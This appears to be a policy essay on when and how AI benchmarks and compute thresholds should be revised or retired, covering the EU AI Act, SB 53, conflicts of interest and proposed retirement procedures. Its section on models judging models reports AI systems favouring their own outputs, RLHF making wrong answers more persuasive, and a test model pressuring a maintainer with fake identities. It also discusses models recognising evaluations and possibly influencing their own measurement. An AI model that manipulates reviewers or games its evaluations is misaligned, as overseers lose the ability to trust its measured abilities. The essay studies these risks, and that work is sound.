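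The US government was setting up its own testing in the same period. Constantin wrote in July 2026 that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models. A June executive order also called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to such models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Classified tests are harder for developers to train on, but outside researchers can't tell when the tests are saturated.

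### Computation as a legal threshold

Lawmakers have mostly avoided naming benchmarks. The European Union's AI Act instead sets a threshold for training computation. If a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, test for and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

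Computation is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a model can't lower it by doing badly on a test. But it is still a proxy for ability, and the AI Act allows for errors in both directions. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users.

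Article 51(3) also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when advances in the technology, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, make this necessary. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new vote on the whole law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic keeps its legal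 commitments in a separate compliance document, so it can revise its voluntary policy more freely.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess each year whether the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model, need updating. The first assessment is due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

Anthropic's 2026 models are a difficult case for that first review. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026. He said that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). McCandlish added on X that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that many had used far fewer operations, according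 to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

If Kaplan counts operations as SB 53 does, most of those models are not frontier models under California law. The law would not require transparency reports for them, though Anthropic publishes long system cards anyway. The EU threshold may still cover them, because a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations can exceed 10²⁵.

### Overtaken or avoided

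A model can fall below a threshold because developers have learned to do more with less computation, in which case the threshold is out of date. It can also fall below because its developer gamed the threshold by deliberately staying under it.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early about progress of the first kind. He argued that laws largely assumed that ability came from larger pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer when they answer. Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than its predecessor. The article attributes the pause in growth to a chip shortage and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve performance, neither of which is related to the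 law.

If developers were deliberately avoiding SB 53, many models would probably cluster just below 10²⁶ operations, because stopping there would escape the law while giving up the least computation. McCandlish's remark that many Claude models used far less suggests that efficiency is the main explanation. It isn't proof, since Anthropic has not published a figure for each model. McCandlish also said that people often overestimate the computation behind Anthropic's models, so a regulator can't rely on outside estimates to find a cluster.

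The two problems need different remedies. If progress has overtaken the threshold, lawmakers can lower the number or add a measure of ability, though a lower number will also cover weaker models from smaller companies. If developers are avoiding the threshold, they can try to stay under a lower one too, so rules about what counts toward the total, such as SB 53's inclusion of reinforcement learning, are more useful.

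A dispute about another possible threshold shows how one limit can fail in both ways. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought it a useful measure but noted that different ways of dividing text into units make the numbers hard to compare. Kaplan welcomed the data but objected that loss doesn't register what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. IT之家 gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, using an index that Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI's combined measure of ability:

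| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The limit would have failed because of technical progress, as OpenAI had found another way to improve its models. Kaplan also expects developers to adapt deliberately. He warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores if the training tasks are flawed.

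### How fast thresholds and tests go out of date

A fixed threshold for training computation becomes a less reliable guide to a model's capability as algorithms improve. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the figure Anthropic uses as an illustration in its policy. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year, and with 10²⁵ in about two years and one month. EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ in December 2023. After three years of such gains, a model just below that threshold could match one that would have needed about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations when they chose it.

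Benchmarks can lose their value within months, and only company policies have changed at a similar speed:

| Metric or rule | Time |
|---|---|
| Public cyber benchmarks | Armadin's agents beat them all within four weeks |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after four and a half months |
| Anthropic's safety policy | Five versions in four and a half months |
| AI Act thresholds | Preparation of a delegated act, then three months for objections, which Parliament or the Council can extend by another three |
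| SB 53 definitions | A yearly recommendation, then a new state law, which normally takes effect the following January |

If California's first review recommends a lower threshold in January 2027 and the legislature agrees that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. At the illustrative rate, models trained just below 10²⁶ operations would be about three times as efficient by then. This delay is substantial, but a yearly review can keep a computation threshold roughly current if lawmakers act on it.

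The same procedures are too slow for a named benchmark. Suppose the Commission had adopted SWE-Bench Pro as an official indicator on 23 February 2026, the day OpenAI recommended it, and Parliament had used the full six months to consider it. The rule would have taken effect in late August, about six weeks after OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

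## How can the people who decide be influenced or misled?

Someone has to judge that a metric no longer works, whether it ends by law or by a company's announcement. That person often works for a company the metric ranks, takes money from one, or depends on one for information. AI models now do part of the checking too, including models whose own scores are at stake.

### Reasons to keep a metric and reasons to drop one

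A developer gains by keeping a metric on which its models do well. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that changing benchmarks breaks the continuity of a leaderboard, undermines claims the developer has already made and complicates its publicity. A benchmark's creators also have past papers, software and a reputation to protect. A developer can also gain by discrediting a test on which a rival leads or its own progress has stalled. In tests of dangerous abilities, a low score makes a model look safer, so a developer has reason to keep a test on which its models score low and attack one on which they score high.

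OpenAI's two withdrawals from the SWE-bench family fit this pattern. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the top score, 80.9%, according to Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*. When OpenAI withdrew support for SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic led that test by more than 20 points.

The innocent explanation is that the companies that use a benchmark know its faults best. They run it on every new model and study the failures, and they look harder when scores stop rising, which is why OpenAI did its first audit. Scores can stall because a test is broken, but a stall also gives a company a motive to attack the test, so the timing of a withdrawal is weak evidence of the motive.

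The evidence mostly supports OpenAI. The company first noticed contamination in its own models. Epoch AI, which doesn't compete with OpenAI, also labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". When Scale repaired SWE-Bench Pro, it found about as many faulty tasks as OpenAI had estimated. OpenAI had a conflict of interest, but nobody has shown that this distorted the results.

A self-interested developer can still skew which benchmarks are retired by choosing which ones to audit, even if every audit is correct. Suppose two equally good developers each lead on five of ten benchmarks, and all ten have enough faults to justify retirement. If one developer audits only the five on which it trails, and those five are retired, it will lead on every benchmark that remains.

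### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside as a holdout set. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else.

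The public learned about this in stages. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Epoch needed permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI did not grant it until shortly before announcing its o3 model. Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but not that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. It disclosed those facts only after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the funding in January 2025.

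By then OpenAI had advertised o3's score of 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. The contract doesn't fully explain why they weren't told, since Epoch concedes that it could have said an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch also concedes that it should have been more open.

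OpenAI therefore had a documented influence on what the public knew and when. There is no comparable evidence that it trained o3 on the problems or that the score was false. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the result accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

A holdout set of 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage from having seen the solutions to the other 250. If a model scores 25% on those 250, its score on the holdout would have to be about 13 points lower before chance became an unlikely explanation.

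Epoch also had philanthropic funding. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists about $13 million in grants from Coefficient Giving before the dispute, and almost $35 million since. Such funding makes it easier to turn down a company's terms, but Epoch had accepted OpenAI's because a benchmark on this scale was expensive to build.

Arena's conflict of interest is more commercial. It began as a university research project, became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million from investors that year. It also sells evaluation services to AI developers, so the companies it ranks can be its customers. The money gives Arena a reason to keep large developers happy, but there is no public evidence that a payment has changed a ranking or a rule. Arena's rules for unreleased models date from March 2024, before it became a company, so the money can't explain why it first allowed private testing.

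### Access on a company's terms

Evaluators outside a company also depend on it for access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. This has been true of government evaluators too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both bodies as voluntary. A company that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions may be able to refuse access next time.

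METR writes that its need for good relationships with companies influenced both the design of the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and some of its judgements. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and unpublished information for the report. METR objected to relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. This is more than a conflict of interest, because METR itself confirms the influence. METR stands by its conclusions, however, and none of this shows that they were wrong.

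Until they approved the use of their information, the companies could also leave the exercise without public notice. A reader therefore can't tell from the list of four participants whether a fifth joined, disliked what METR found and left.

The terms of publication vary from one arrangement to another. The table draws on Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), METR's own account, CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

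| Arrangement | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|
| Outside tests for OpenAI's system cards, 2025 | OpenAI has the final say on what appears in the card. Evaluators need approval to publish results from before the release, but not from their own tests of the released model |
| METR's risk report on four companies, early 2026 | METR needs no approval for the report, but companies may redact or anonymise their own unpublished information |
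| METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | Only a broad summary of a 61-page report. OpenAI may redact sensitive information, and the evaluators can't independently disclose the redactions |
| Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

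Apollo's terms are the most open about what is missing. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

In November, OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its four "embedded assessors". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers access to some of its researchers' resources, such as source code, training data and unreleased models, depending on what each assessment needs.

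Critics say this falls short of the promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of an assessor's team and choose which employees they speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

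An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released anyway.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

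Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had needed the inbox for earlier work and couldn't get the IT staff to remove her access. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three wrote in a joint letter that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

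OpenAI denied that it had fired the three researchers for raising safety concerns. In a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

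According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, a later report said that OpenAI had been investigating a leak about the design of its Astra model and had found disappearing messages on the researchers' phones. The researchers deny being the source of the leak.

In both accounts, therefore, contact with an outside evaluator played some part in the dismissals. They differ on whether this contact broke any rules and how much else was involved. OpenAI has not published its evidence and METR declined to comment, so outsiders can't settle the question. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz writes that most outside commentators believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record, but he accepts that a company with good reasons might be unable to share them.

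The effect on evaluators depends less on who is right than on whether employees know which conversations the company allows. If they don't know, the careful ones will say less. Wang said she feared that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". This is a prediction, and there is no public evidence yet that anyone has kept information from an assessor. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but METR was among the assessors OpenAI named six weeks later.

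### Accurate evidence, wrong decision

An honest and competent panel can make the wrong decision based on genuine results if someone else chooses which ones it sees. Suppose a panel will retire a benchmark if models score at least five points lower on fresh questions, and the true drop is six points. A company tests its model on five fresh sets of 500 questions each. If the model gets about 75% right, each result will typically vary by about two points through chance. The smallest of the five drops will average about four points and the largest about eight. The company can show the panel only the smallest drop if it wants to keep the benchmark, or only the largest if it wants to discredit it.

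The panel could correct for this if it knew that the company had run five tests. It is less likely to do so if it doesn't know that anything is missing, so redactions that evaluators can't mention are worse than visible ones.

Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion even when nobody is hiding anything. The Decoder, for example, applied OpenAI's figure of 59.4% faulty tasks to the whole of SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI had stated which tasks the figure covered. Clauday noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro, and concluded that half of the model's apparent skill was "leakage". But Scale designed SWE-Bench Pro to be harder, so a model with no memorised answers would also score lower on it.

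*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that whoever selects and summarises the evidence can gain control of a decision that someone else still signs. Approving a polished draft is easier than checking the records behind it. Niu's examples come from imperial China. In the Tang dynasty, emperors who found the civil service too slow had palace eunuchs carry urgent military messages. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to put some reports first and delay others, and so to decide which problems the emperor treated as urgent.

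Niu also compares countries between 2016 and 2024 and finds that those with more capable, digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after accounting for the growth of their AI industries. This is weak evidence for the argument, because well-run countries may actually have fewer failures. The historical mechanism is more relevant to benchmarks. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers examined 286 tasks chosen by an automatic filter. They could overrule the filter on those tasks but never saw the other 445.

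### Models that judge models

AI models did much of the work in OpenAI's audits by questioning other models, judging their replies and flagging suspicious tasks. A model may be biased when it judges its own answers or those of a closely related model.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared models' verdicts with people's. GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude's won about 25% more often when Claude was. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the team had too little data to be sure of a general bias. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found stronger evidence in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They trained models to recognise their own text, and the better a model became at this, the more it preferred that text. These models were much weaker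 than the ones companies now use as judges, so the size of the effect may be quite different today.

People can catch a biased judge only if they are not easily misled themselves. Niu cites research by Sharma and colleagues that found language models systematically agree with users' opinions, even mistaken ones. A reviewer who already suspects that a benchmark is broken may therefore ask a model, get agreement, and mistake it for independent evidence.

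Training on human approval can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check answers that a model wrote before and after this kind of training. Nobody had trained the model to deceive, and it did not get better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often after the training, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

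A model may also pressure a reviewer directly. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model used fake online identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

Evaluators use AI assistants despite these problems because there is too much material for people to read. METR and Redwood's researchers relied heavily on AI agents when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. A discussion of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, cites a case in which an AI analyst described another agent's misconduct too mildly, though the investigators found no evidence that it did this deliberately.

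Testing a judge model on cases with known answers can reveal ordinary mistakes, but is less reliable if the model can recognise the test. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell an evaluation from real use, and that some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly when researchers suppressed this awareness.

There is no publicly known case of a model steering a decision to retire a metric. The nearest case is Anthropic's use of Claude Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the software for the model's own evaluations. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the model's system card, quotes Anthropic's admission that a misaligned model could use such work to influence how its abilities are measured. Anthropic found no sign that this had happened. Another commentary, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, objects that most of the card consists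 of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision.

A model could bias a retirement decision without planning to, though this is conjecture. A model that reviews a task it has failed may judge its own solution correct and the test faulty. If many models make the same mistake, the reviewer may wrongly flag hard but fair tasks, and the benchmark would lose the tasks that still separate good models from better ones. In OpenAI's second audit, engineers judged more tasks to be broken than the AI agents did, which is some evidence against this. The audit points to the opposite error, in which a model overlooks weak tests that accept wrong answers. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in more than twice as many tasks as the agents did.

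### Gaming the rule for retirement

Fixed rules for retiring metrics would leave less room for this kind of influence. But a rule for detecting compromised metrics relies on its own measurement, which people can also game.

Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index, for example, depends on the scores of the best and fifth-best models. With 500 questions and scores of 90% and 85%, the index is 0.77, above the 0.7 threshold for high saturation. If the developer of the fifth-best model withholds it and the next model scores 83%, the index falls to 0.62 and the benchmark no longer counts as highly saturated. A developer that wants the benchmark retired can submit four near-copies of the leading model, which raises the index to 1. There is no sign that anyone has done either, but nobody has had a reason to, because no organisation yet uses this index to retire benchmarks.

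Other rules have similar weaknesses. If evaluators retire any test whose answers leak, a company that does badly on a test could leak its answers to get it retired. If they retire a test when they catch too many models cheating, the test will last longer when models hide their cheating well. Undetected cheating would have raised METR's official time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR can count only the cheating it detects as failure.

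Decision-makers can also become too confident in a benchmark because it passed a check. This happened when OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro after a check that could detect only memorised answers.

Criteria without fixed thresholds, like those of San Joaquin and colleagues, are harder to game with numbers. But they give the people who apply them more discretion, which gives others more reason to influence those people.

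A second check helps only if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent checks each miss 20% of compromised metrics, together they miss 4%. If both rely on the same company's data or on closely related models, they may miss nearly the same 20%. When OpenAI searched for memorised answers in SWE-bench Verified, it used AI models to check the work of other AI models, and it mentions a manual review only for the strong examples it published.

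## What procedures have been proposed for revising or retiring metrics?

Several proposals would settle in advance who may retire a metric, on what evidence and with how much notice. The most detailed builds on earlier work about datasets, the collections of text or images used to train and test models. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) examined six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or cut down, and found that several remained in use. Microsoft deleted MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs, in 2019, after an investigation found that it included private individuals who had not consented. The dataset's website gave no reason. Within two months someone had uploaded a copy to a file-sharing site, and researchers went on to use the data hundreds of times in published papers.

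A corrected test does not always replace the faulty one. Up to 10% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular image-classification datasets, had duplicates in the training images. Researchers released a corrected version, but others kept using the original.

Luccioni and colleagues propose that creators publish a report whenever they withdraw a dataset. The report would give the reasons, a plan for limiting disruption, a way to appeal, a timeline, and rules for later access, for example by historians or courts. Conferences would ask authors to confirm that their papers don't use withdrawn data. Each dataset would have a permanent identifier, and a central site would list its status. The procedure is voluntary, but in the United States a company that publicly promised to follow it could face action from consumer-protection authorities if it broke that promise.

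### Assessment, report and notification

San Joaquin and colleagues adapted this procedure to benchmarks in 2025 and divided it into three phases. They expect benchmarks to be easier to retire than training data, because developers can run a replacement test on an existing model straight away.

In the assessment phase, the benchmark's creator or an outside body regularly checks it against criteria such as saturation and contamination. The assessors track scores, read new criticism and ask users for feedback. A review board of independent experts takes part, and if an outside body runs the assessment, it must also consult the creator. Anyone who disputes the result can appeal. The appeals process needs at least a contact person, a timeline and a way to propose repairing the benchmark instead of retiring all of it. San Joaquin and colleagues do not specify who appoints the board, how it votes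 or whether a retirement takes effect during an appeal.

The report then explains the decision and the evidence, which parts of the benchmark remain valid, when the change takes effect, what to use instead and how to read old results. San Joaquin and colleagues wrote two partly fictional example reports, with real faults but invented dates. One, dated May 2025, announces that the original SWE-bench will be partly retired in November and names SWE-bench Verified as the replacement. OpenAI actually dropped SWE-bench Verified about three months after the invented November changeover, so six months' notice is a long time for a coding benchmark.

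The sample report for SWE-bench rules out using old scores for comparisons, while the one for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version, tells users to recalculate old scores without the retired tasks. Recalculating is possible only if someone has kept the result for each task.

In the notification phase, the notice appears wherever the creators originally published the benchmark. Catalogues and papers mark the benchmark as retired, much as journals mark retracted articles. People who rely on it for critical systems receive the notice directly.

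San Joaquin and colleagues would let outside bodies retire a benchmark, because its creators may be unwilling to do so or no longer around. They imagine a university group that built a test of whether models can help make controlled chemicals, and a government safety institute that finds the test inadequate. If the group has run out of money and doesn't reply within a set period, the institute retires the test. In an urgent case, it retires the test first and tells the group afterwards. The group can then appeal and offer an improved version, and the institute updates its report to point to the new version.

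Such bodies would publish "deprecation lists" of benchmarks that people should no longer use for a particular purpose. The lists would vary by context, because a company checking its own product during development needs different tests from a regulator judging a public release.

The framework includes a blueprint for the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The Office would review benchmarks for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. It would examine companies' published scores, consult experts and run models itself where necessary. After listing a benchmark, it would notify national authorities, and companies that sell models in the EU would have to update their technical reports by a deadline.

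San Joaquin and colleagues find a legal basis for this in the AI Act, which lets the Commission supplement the benchmarks used to classify models. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which take months, so the Office could probably publish an advisory list much sooner than a binding one.

### Planning the end at the beginning

A benchmark's creators can agree to a retirement procedure more easily before anyone has a high score to defend. *BetterBench*, a 2024 study by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, draws partly on interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. It treats retirement as the last of five stages in a benchmark's life, when the creators tell users their plan, suggest alternatives, archive the data and code, and mark the benchmark "retired".

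Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, none of which covers retirement, because they could not judge the retirement of benchmarks that were still in use. Some of the criteria would still help evaluators decide whether to retire a benchmark. For example, a stated maximum score makes saturation easier to recognise. Evaluators also need to know how much scores vary by chance, but 14 of the 24 benchmarks came without repeated runs or any estimate of uncertainty.

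Manheim recommends that designers set a date or interval for reviewing a metric and list events that would trigger an earlier review. A sunset clause goes further by making expiry the default. In a 2026 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco call for a sunset clause in every major evaluation framework. They expect all metrics to decay under enough pressure, so they see expiry as normal maintenance.

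The sunset clause is part of a larger proposal called governing by learning. One of its principles is reflexive oversight, in which overseers examine their own measurements as well as the AI. One example in the proposal is a platform whose AI learns to promote divisive posts because they increase "user engagement". The company would regularly bring together engineers, independent researchers and affected users to ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure, rather than asking only whether engagement has risen.

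Gasser and colleagues also propose using several metrics that constrain one another instead of a single combined score. A hiring system might have separate measures for how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether its results hold for new kinds of applicants. Separate scores would show if a developer had improved one measure at the expense of another, which an average could hide. Manheim adds that extra metrics help little if people can exploit them all in the same way. For example, three coding benchmarks are no harder to game than one if they all leave the solution in the code's history.

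When a metric fails, the essay recommends "double loop learning", a term from the management theorist Chris Argyris. Single-loop learning means replacing the failed metric with a better one, while double-loop learning also involves asking why the old metric had seemed adequate. When OpenAI replaced SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, it looked for a test that models had not memorised. In a double-loop review, OpenAI might also have asked why memory had seemed to be the only way a model could obtain an answer, when agents can also look things up.

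Reviewers can answer that kind of question only if someone wrote down the original assumptions. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a record for AI systems. Developers would keep updating a document that explains what the system optimises, why they chose that goal and what evidence would challenge their assumptions. Benchmark creators could keep a similar record.

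Gasser and colleagues find a precedent in medicine. They say recent guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has companies with AI-enabled medical devices submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes how the device will change after release and how the company will validate each change. So a regulator can approve a procedure for change in advance, without knowing every result. But a retirement protocol covers changes to the test rather than the product, and a developer with a high score may not want the test to change, whereas a device maker wants its changes approved.

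### Replacing the questions all the time

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a benchmark that constantly replaces its questions and so would not need to be retired all at once. It is based on supervised exams for people. In the full design, all models take secret tests in the same sealed environment.

Contributors write the tests and the scoring programs. Before a test is used, its author submits a hash, a short code calculated from the files. If the author later changes the files, the hash no longer matches, so nobody can quietly swap the questions after seeing the results. Each registered model takes the test once. At least three reviewers rate its quality from −1 to 2, and the test gets a weight in the models' final scores:

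weight = max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation/100))

PeerBench keeps a fixed number of live tests. As new ones arrive, it retires tests with zero weight, or the oldest test if none has zero weight. It then publishes the retired tests with the models' answers and the reviews, so anyone can check them. A published test never counts towards a later model's score.

The formula strongly favors established contributors. A test that reviewers rate at 0 still gets a weight of 0.6 if its author has a reputation of 200. A newcomer with no reputation would need a rating of about 0.86 for the same weight. Wohnig and colleagues say the formula is open to change. Their rule for reviewers is also risky, because reviewers gain reputation by agreeing with the consensus and can see one another's ratings. A reviewer who notices a fault that others missed would lose reputation for reporting it.

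Constantly replacing questions also makes results harder to compare. If the organisers replace the oldest fifth every month, models tested in January and June will have answered none of the same questions. Wohnig and colleagues could avoid this by testing all models together at set times, but developers would have to wait for results, and contributors would have to supply a new secret test each time.

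Wohnig and colleagues favour immediate scoring in their PeerBench prototype. A company may then see questions when PeerBench tests one of its models, and those questions could end up in the training data for its next model. The new model's first score is therefore provisional until the older tests are retired. Wohnig and colleagues intend PeerBench to certify results alongside open benchmarks, which researchers would still use for everyday work.

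### A metric as an incomplete contract

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation, but almost no real contract does. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply the theory of incomplete contracts to reward functions, which specify what an AI system should pursue. They argue that designers routinely and predictably leave gaps in them, because they can't foresee every case or can't express everything they want in a form a machine can use.

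The paper is about training AI, but a benchmark's scoring rule has the same kind of gap. SWE-Bench Pro's rule gave credit for any patch that passed the tests and didn't address patches the model had copied from the code's history.

People sometimes leave contracts incomplete on purpose because they expect to know more later. They may plan to renegotiate, or let a third party such as a judge fill the gaps. For a benchmark, a scheduled review would serve as the renegotiation and an independent board as the third party. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on updating proxies gives a mathematical reason to revise a metric regularly, and contract theory raises the question of who should have the power to revise it.

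According to the theory, control over whatever a contract leaves open should go to the party whose decisions most affect the joint profit. For a benchmark, that could be a leading developer, which has the models and the records of their runs. But this allocation is meant to maximise value for the parties to the contract. Customers and the public also rely on test scores but are not parties, which is a reason to give control to someone independent.

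A board's formal independence may not be enough. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an economic model that distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to put a decision into practice. A board that can see only the transcripts a company selects has formal authority but little real authority.

The existing contract also affects any renegotiation, because it determines what happens if the parties fail to agree. The developer in first place can hold out for a test that suits its models if the current benchmark stays valid until everyone accepts a replacement. With a fixed expiry date, holding out no longer preserves the lead.

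### SWE-Bench Pro under a full protocol

Nobody has run a benchmark through all of these procedures. The table shows how they might have worked for SWE-Bench Pro. It combines steps from several proposals and fills the gaps with illustrative steps. All the numbers of days, people and tasks are also illustrative.

| Step | What would happen | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Scale names a contact, lists the events that trigger a review and sets an expiry date one year ahead | Contact and retirement plan: San Joaquin and colleagues. Triggers: Manheim. Expiry: Gasser and colleagues |
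| Trigger | A user shows that models can read the solution in the code's history, and Scale has 14 days to check | Illustrative |
| Interim status | The scores stay online with the label "under review", and nobody may use them to show that a model is safe | Illustrative |
| Evidence | Independent testers rerun leading models with the history removed and the internet blocked, and engineers audit 100 random tasks, including ones that models passed | Assessment phase: San Joaquin and colleagues. The tests are illustrative |
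| Vote | A board of seven decides within 60 days. Companies that the benchmark ranks, its owner and sellers of rival benchmarks may give evidence but not vote | Independent board: San Joaquin and colleagues. Rotating members from several institutions: Wohnig and colleagues. Voting rules are illustrative |
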